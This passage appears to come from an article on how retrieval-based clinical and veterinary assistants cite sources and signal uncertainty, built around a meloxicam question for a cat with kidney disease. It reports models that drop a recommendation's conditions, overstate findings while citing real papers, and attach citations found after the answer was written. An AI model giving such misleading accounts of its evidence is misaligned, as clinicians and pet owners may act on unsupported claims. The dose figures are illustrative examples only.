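One simpler safeguard is a relevance threshold, which stops the system from answering or makes it search again when no passage scores high enough. This takes little computation because it happens before the model writes anything, but for the same reason it can't catch errors the model makes afterwards. The answers in the *VetScore* study came from articles that had already passed a relevance filter, and the experts still found almost half of the claims unsupported by their excerpts.

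The other safeguard is to show only text copied from the sources. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes VerbatimRAG, an open-source system that does this. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation is exact, so this safeguard doesn't depend on a judge. The table compares the three methods on faults that could affect the answer about the cat.

| Fault | Relevance threshold | Claim check | Only verbatim quotations |
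|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds only passages about dogs | Stops the answer if the score reflects species | Should fail claims about cats | The vet can notice, if the quotation names the species |
| The model drops the word "stable" from the guidelines | No effect | Should catch it | Can't happen unless the quotation is cut short |
| The passage misprints the dose | No effect | Passes the wrong dose | Repeats the wrong dose |
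| The search misses the European label | No effect | Passes the incomplete answer | Leaves the label out too |

Quotations prevent bad paraphrasing, but a model or a search tool still has to choose them, and even an exact quotation can mislead. The FDA's sentence about oral meloxicam, for example, would mislead a vet in Ireland. Quotations also can't explain why two sources disagree or provide a figure that has to be calculated. No document states, for example, that a 4 kg cat needs 0.08 to 0.4 ml of the suspension.

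Combining methods would suit this case better than using any one alone. The assistant could explain the conflict between the label and the guidelines in its own words and quote the dose range and the contraindication alongside. Software could confirm that the quotations are exact and recalculate the volume from the cat's weight, so the judge model would only need to check the explanation.

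## What to tell users about sources and uncertainty

After an automatic check, the reader still has to decide whether to believe the answer. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* gives physicians the usual advice to prefer tools that cite sources and then evaluate those sources. In experiments, people trust answers more when they include citations, but seldom check the citations.

### What citations do to readers

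For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw citations to web pages that matched the answer, while others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

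Citations raised participants' trust in answers, and five had no more effect than one. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with matching ones, but according to the abstract, even random citations raised trust. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73).

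Users can spot a random citation by glancing at its web address, but not a post-rationalised one, because it usually fits the claim. Even the matching citations in this experiment couldn't have influenced the answers, because the software searched the web for them after ChatGPT had finished writing.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, mostly about public policy. Broken or made-up references raised trust as much as valid ones. But the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, and not for those on universal healthcare or adult vaccines. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, so it doesn't show how often people acted on a wrong answer.

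By contrast, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that sources can make readers less likely to accept wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers shown alone and 68.2% of those shown with three sources. Adding an explanation brought agreement back up to 76.9%.

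The type of source probably explains much of the difference between these studies. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used real pages that tended to contain the right answer, so anyone who opened one could discover that the assistant was wrong. Readers don't have that chance when an assistant picks passages because they agree with its answer. Even with good sources, participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source.

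The participants in these three experiments were members of the public, and few of the questions were medical. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts less and did worse.

### Physicians who read the passages

Chanda and colleagues tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a retrieval-based assistant's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians had to mark whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

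The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the assistant was right at first, but not both.

| Who was right at first | What the physician did | At least one passage seemed to support the assistant | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The physician | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

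When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the team didn't control which answers seemed supported, so a physician who already found the assistant convincing may have judged its passages more generously. The study also had no group without citations, and some physicians may have improved because they thought about the question twice.

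Still, the result is worrying because these physicians had every cited passage in front of them, with the relevant sentences highlighted, so failing to open the source can't explain their errors. Chanda and colleagues think a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it doesn't establish the answer.

Showing the model's reasoning doesn't reliably help users judge which answers to trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians who could see a model's reasoning trace still trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

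### What an honest answer has to separate

A fluent answer makes all its claims look equally well founded. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper whose proposals nobody has tested yet, points out that such an answer doesn't naturally show which statements the system retrieved, inferred or generated. The reader needs to know, because each kind of statement calls for a different check:

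- **What a source says.** The reader can open the source and compare.
- **What the model inferred.** No document may contain the conclusion, so the reader has to check the reasoning or the arithmetic.
- **What the model supplied from memory.** The reader has to find a source elsewhere.
- **What the system searched for and didn't find.** The reader may need to run a test, ask the patient or search another database.

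Citations don't show which claims the model produced from memory, so "no supporting passage found" is a safer label for a claim than "from memory". Software can check, though imperfectly, whether a retrieved passage supports the claim.

The last category needs some detail about the search. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends stating which databases and dates the search covered and its known gaps, such as paywalled papers and sources in other languages. The tool it discusses, which screens studies for guideline writers, caught only about 79% of the relevant studies in one dataset, so readers should not take "not found" to mean "doesn't exist".

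### The meloxicam answer, rewritten

Suppose the assistant gives the vet in Ireland this answer:

> Yes, she can stay on meloxicam. It is safe for cats with kidney disease (feline guidelines). Give 0.4 ml once a day (European label). Her disease is stable, and long-term use does not harm the kidneys (2022 review).

All three documents exist, and the volume is right for one of the two bottles. Suppose also that the note in her record about stable disease has no date. A better answer would be:

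> The sources disagree. The 2024 feline guidelines permit long-term use if kidney disease is stable and a vet has assessed the cat individually, but the European label excludes all cats with impaired kidney function. The owner should know that continuing would go against the label. I did not find the date of her last kidney test. Her record says "no change in a year", but the note is undated, so a vet should confirm that she is stable before she continues. The feline guidelines give a dose of 0.01 to 0.05 mg/kg a day, at the lowest dose that works, with laboratory tests at least every six months. A 2022 review covering dogs and cats describes one study in which low doses did not worsen the usual kidney measures but increased protein in the urine. For a weight of 4 kg, I calculated a dose of 0.04 to 0.2 mg a day, which is 0.08 to 0.4 ml of the 0.5 mg/ml cat suspension. The 1.5 mg/ml dog suspension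 is three times as strong. If she vomits or stops eating, the drug should be stopped and she should be examined, though I found no passage that supports this advice.

Each change responds to a known failure:

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Restores "stable" and the individual assessment | Models drop the conditions attached to a recommendation. |
| Adds the European label's exclusion | An answer can cite a document for one fact and omit another that matters more. |
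| Puts the missing test date before the dose | Models treat missing or undated findings as reassuring. |
| Gives the dose range and the strength of the suspension | A correct volume from the wrong bottle would triple the dose. |
| Reports what the study measured | Models overstate findings while citing a real paper. |
| Separates the calculation | No document contains the volume, so no quotation can support it. |
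| Keeps the advice about vomiting but labels it | Deleting every unsupported claim also removes sound warnings, while forcing a citation invites a false one. |

The new answer is more than four times as long, but takes only about a minute to read. The conflict and the missing test come first, so a vet in a hurry will see them. Nobody has tested whether vets make better decisions with an answer like this one.

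### Ways of showing the evidence

The rewritten answer doesn't settle how much of each source to display. Links are the easiest option for the developer, but readers then have to do most of the checking. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, participants opened a source for only 26% of the answers that included sources. When they opened one, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't, and 60.1% of their final answers were right, compared with 49.2%. Some of that gap may be because more careful people click more.

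None of these experiments compared links with quoted excerpts beside each claim, but the physicians' errors show that reading the passage isn't always enough. Showing every excerpt would also add nearly three minutes of reading to the average answer in the *VetScore* study, which had 31.5 excerpts totaling roughly 4,000 characters. It would make more sense to show excerpts for doses and contraindications and link to the rest.

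A label with the source's date and species, or patient population, adds only a few words. Users could then see that a dose is for dogs or that a guideline is ten years old, which a short excerpt may omit. There is little direct evidence that such labels change decisions. Chanda and colleagues deliberately hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so their study can't show whether physicians would have been more careful if they had seen them.

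Warnings need more care, because they may make people give up on an answer instead of checking it. Li and Aral highlighted text in which the AI supposedly had low confidence, and in one version they also highlighted high-confidence text in a second colour. Both versions lowered trust, including on healthcare and vaccines, and participants clicked less and spent less time on the answers. Li and Aral conclude in their abstract that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but they never tested highlighting high-confidence text alone.

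These results suggest that a few specific warnings are better than colouring every doubtful phrase. A vet who reads "No source gives this dose for cats" knows what to look up. Weighting flags by potential harm can limit warnings to the claims that matter most, though some will be false alarms. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues review earlier studies in which some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on AI appropriately and others didn't, so developers should test the wording too.

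The most drastic option is to decline to answer. The assistant in the physician study rated its evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 benchmark questions, even after up to three rounds of searching. Declining the rest would have left more than half the questions unanswered, which is another reason to give partial answers where possible. The assistant also got about one in seven questions wrong when it had rated its evidence sufficient.

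Chanda and colleagues suggest testing three other designs: a flag for weak retrieval, a label that shows whether a source proves the answer or only matches its topic, and a required check before a physician changes an answer. The required check would slow every decision if it were always on, but it could be worth the time when the change involves a dose. They also propose an experiment that would vary answer correctness and citation quality separately. This would show whether apparent support causes physicians to defer, which their own study could not.

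### Clinicians, patients and pet owners

The rewritten answer suits a vet, who can judge whether the cat is stable and understand what prescribing against a label involves. The cat's owner probably can't do either, and may not be able to check the sources. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust most among participants with less education, so adding more references could reassure the people least able to check them.

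Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 24 studies of chatbots that give health information to patients. The answers were often complex and their citations unreliable. All 24 tested ChatGPT, mostly old versions, and current models can write much more plainly when asked.

For the owner, the assistant should say what to do next and who should decide:

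> Some cats with stable kidney disease can take meloxicam, but the European label advises against it for cats with kidney problems. Ask your vet whether her latest kidney test is recent enough. Don't change the dose yourself. If she vomits or stops eating, don't give the next dose, and call your vet straight away.

This version leaves out the dose range because an owner could use it to adjust the dose without asking a vet. The sources should still be one tap away, and the practice should say whether a vet has checked the advice.

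### What regulators and developers expect

The US FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains when software that advises clinicians counts as a medical device. By law, the software is not a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

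To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify their sources, with the date or version of any guideline, and tell the clinician about missing or unexpected patient data. It also recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overload. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet it, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

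These recommendations are sensible, and the rewritten answer follows most of them. But the fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians can review the evidence, and the physicians who gave up right answers had reviewed it. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases. For assistants that cite sources, these tests should include wrong answers with plausible citations, because a test with only correct answers would miss the problem.

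Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device under the guidance, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some kinds of software. The rules may change again soon. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. It received more than 500, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

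Veterinary tools face no such federal review before sale, but a voluntary standard is taking shape. The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026), a draft from June, lists 23 kinds of information that companies should give to practices. Several would help with the failures in the meloxicam case:

- Companies should present contraindications as prominently as the intended uses.
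- They should name the species, breeds and ages on which they tested the tool, and any gaps in its data.
- They should explain how the tool shows uncertainty, flags doubtful cases and discourages vets from accepting answers automatically.
- They should describe how the tool can go wrong, and supply wording that practices can adapt for clients.

The draft sorts tools into low, moderate and high risk. Decision-support tools are moderate risk if a vet clearly makes the decision, but tools that influence treatment are high risk, so the meloxicam assistant could be either. The company proposes the risk level and the practice checks it. The choice has little effect on disclosure, because the two levels differ on only one of the 23 items, the evidence base, which requires less for a moderate-risk tool.

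The list has no separate item for citations, so a company could complete it without reporting how often its tool's sources support the tool's claims or which documents the tool searches. A practice should ask for both. The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance does warn buyers about a single "% accurate" figure with no context, which some companies use to advertise their tools.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. This is the right aim for a clinical assistant, but it is too general to determine whether an answer should mention a missing kidney test before giving a dose.

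Models also don't always follow these guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models and found that GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's guidelines 79% of the time on average, but less often on some topics, including regulated advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's 84% of the time. These models are now old, and for the main scores, each company's model judged its own answers. A clinic will learn more about how an assistant handles uncertainty by asking it a few questions that its documents can't answer.
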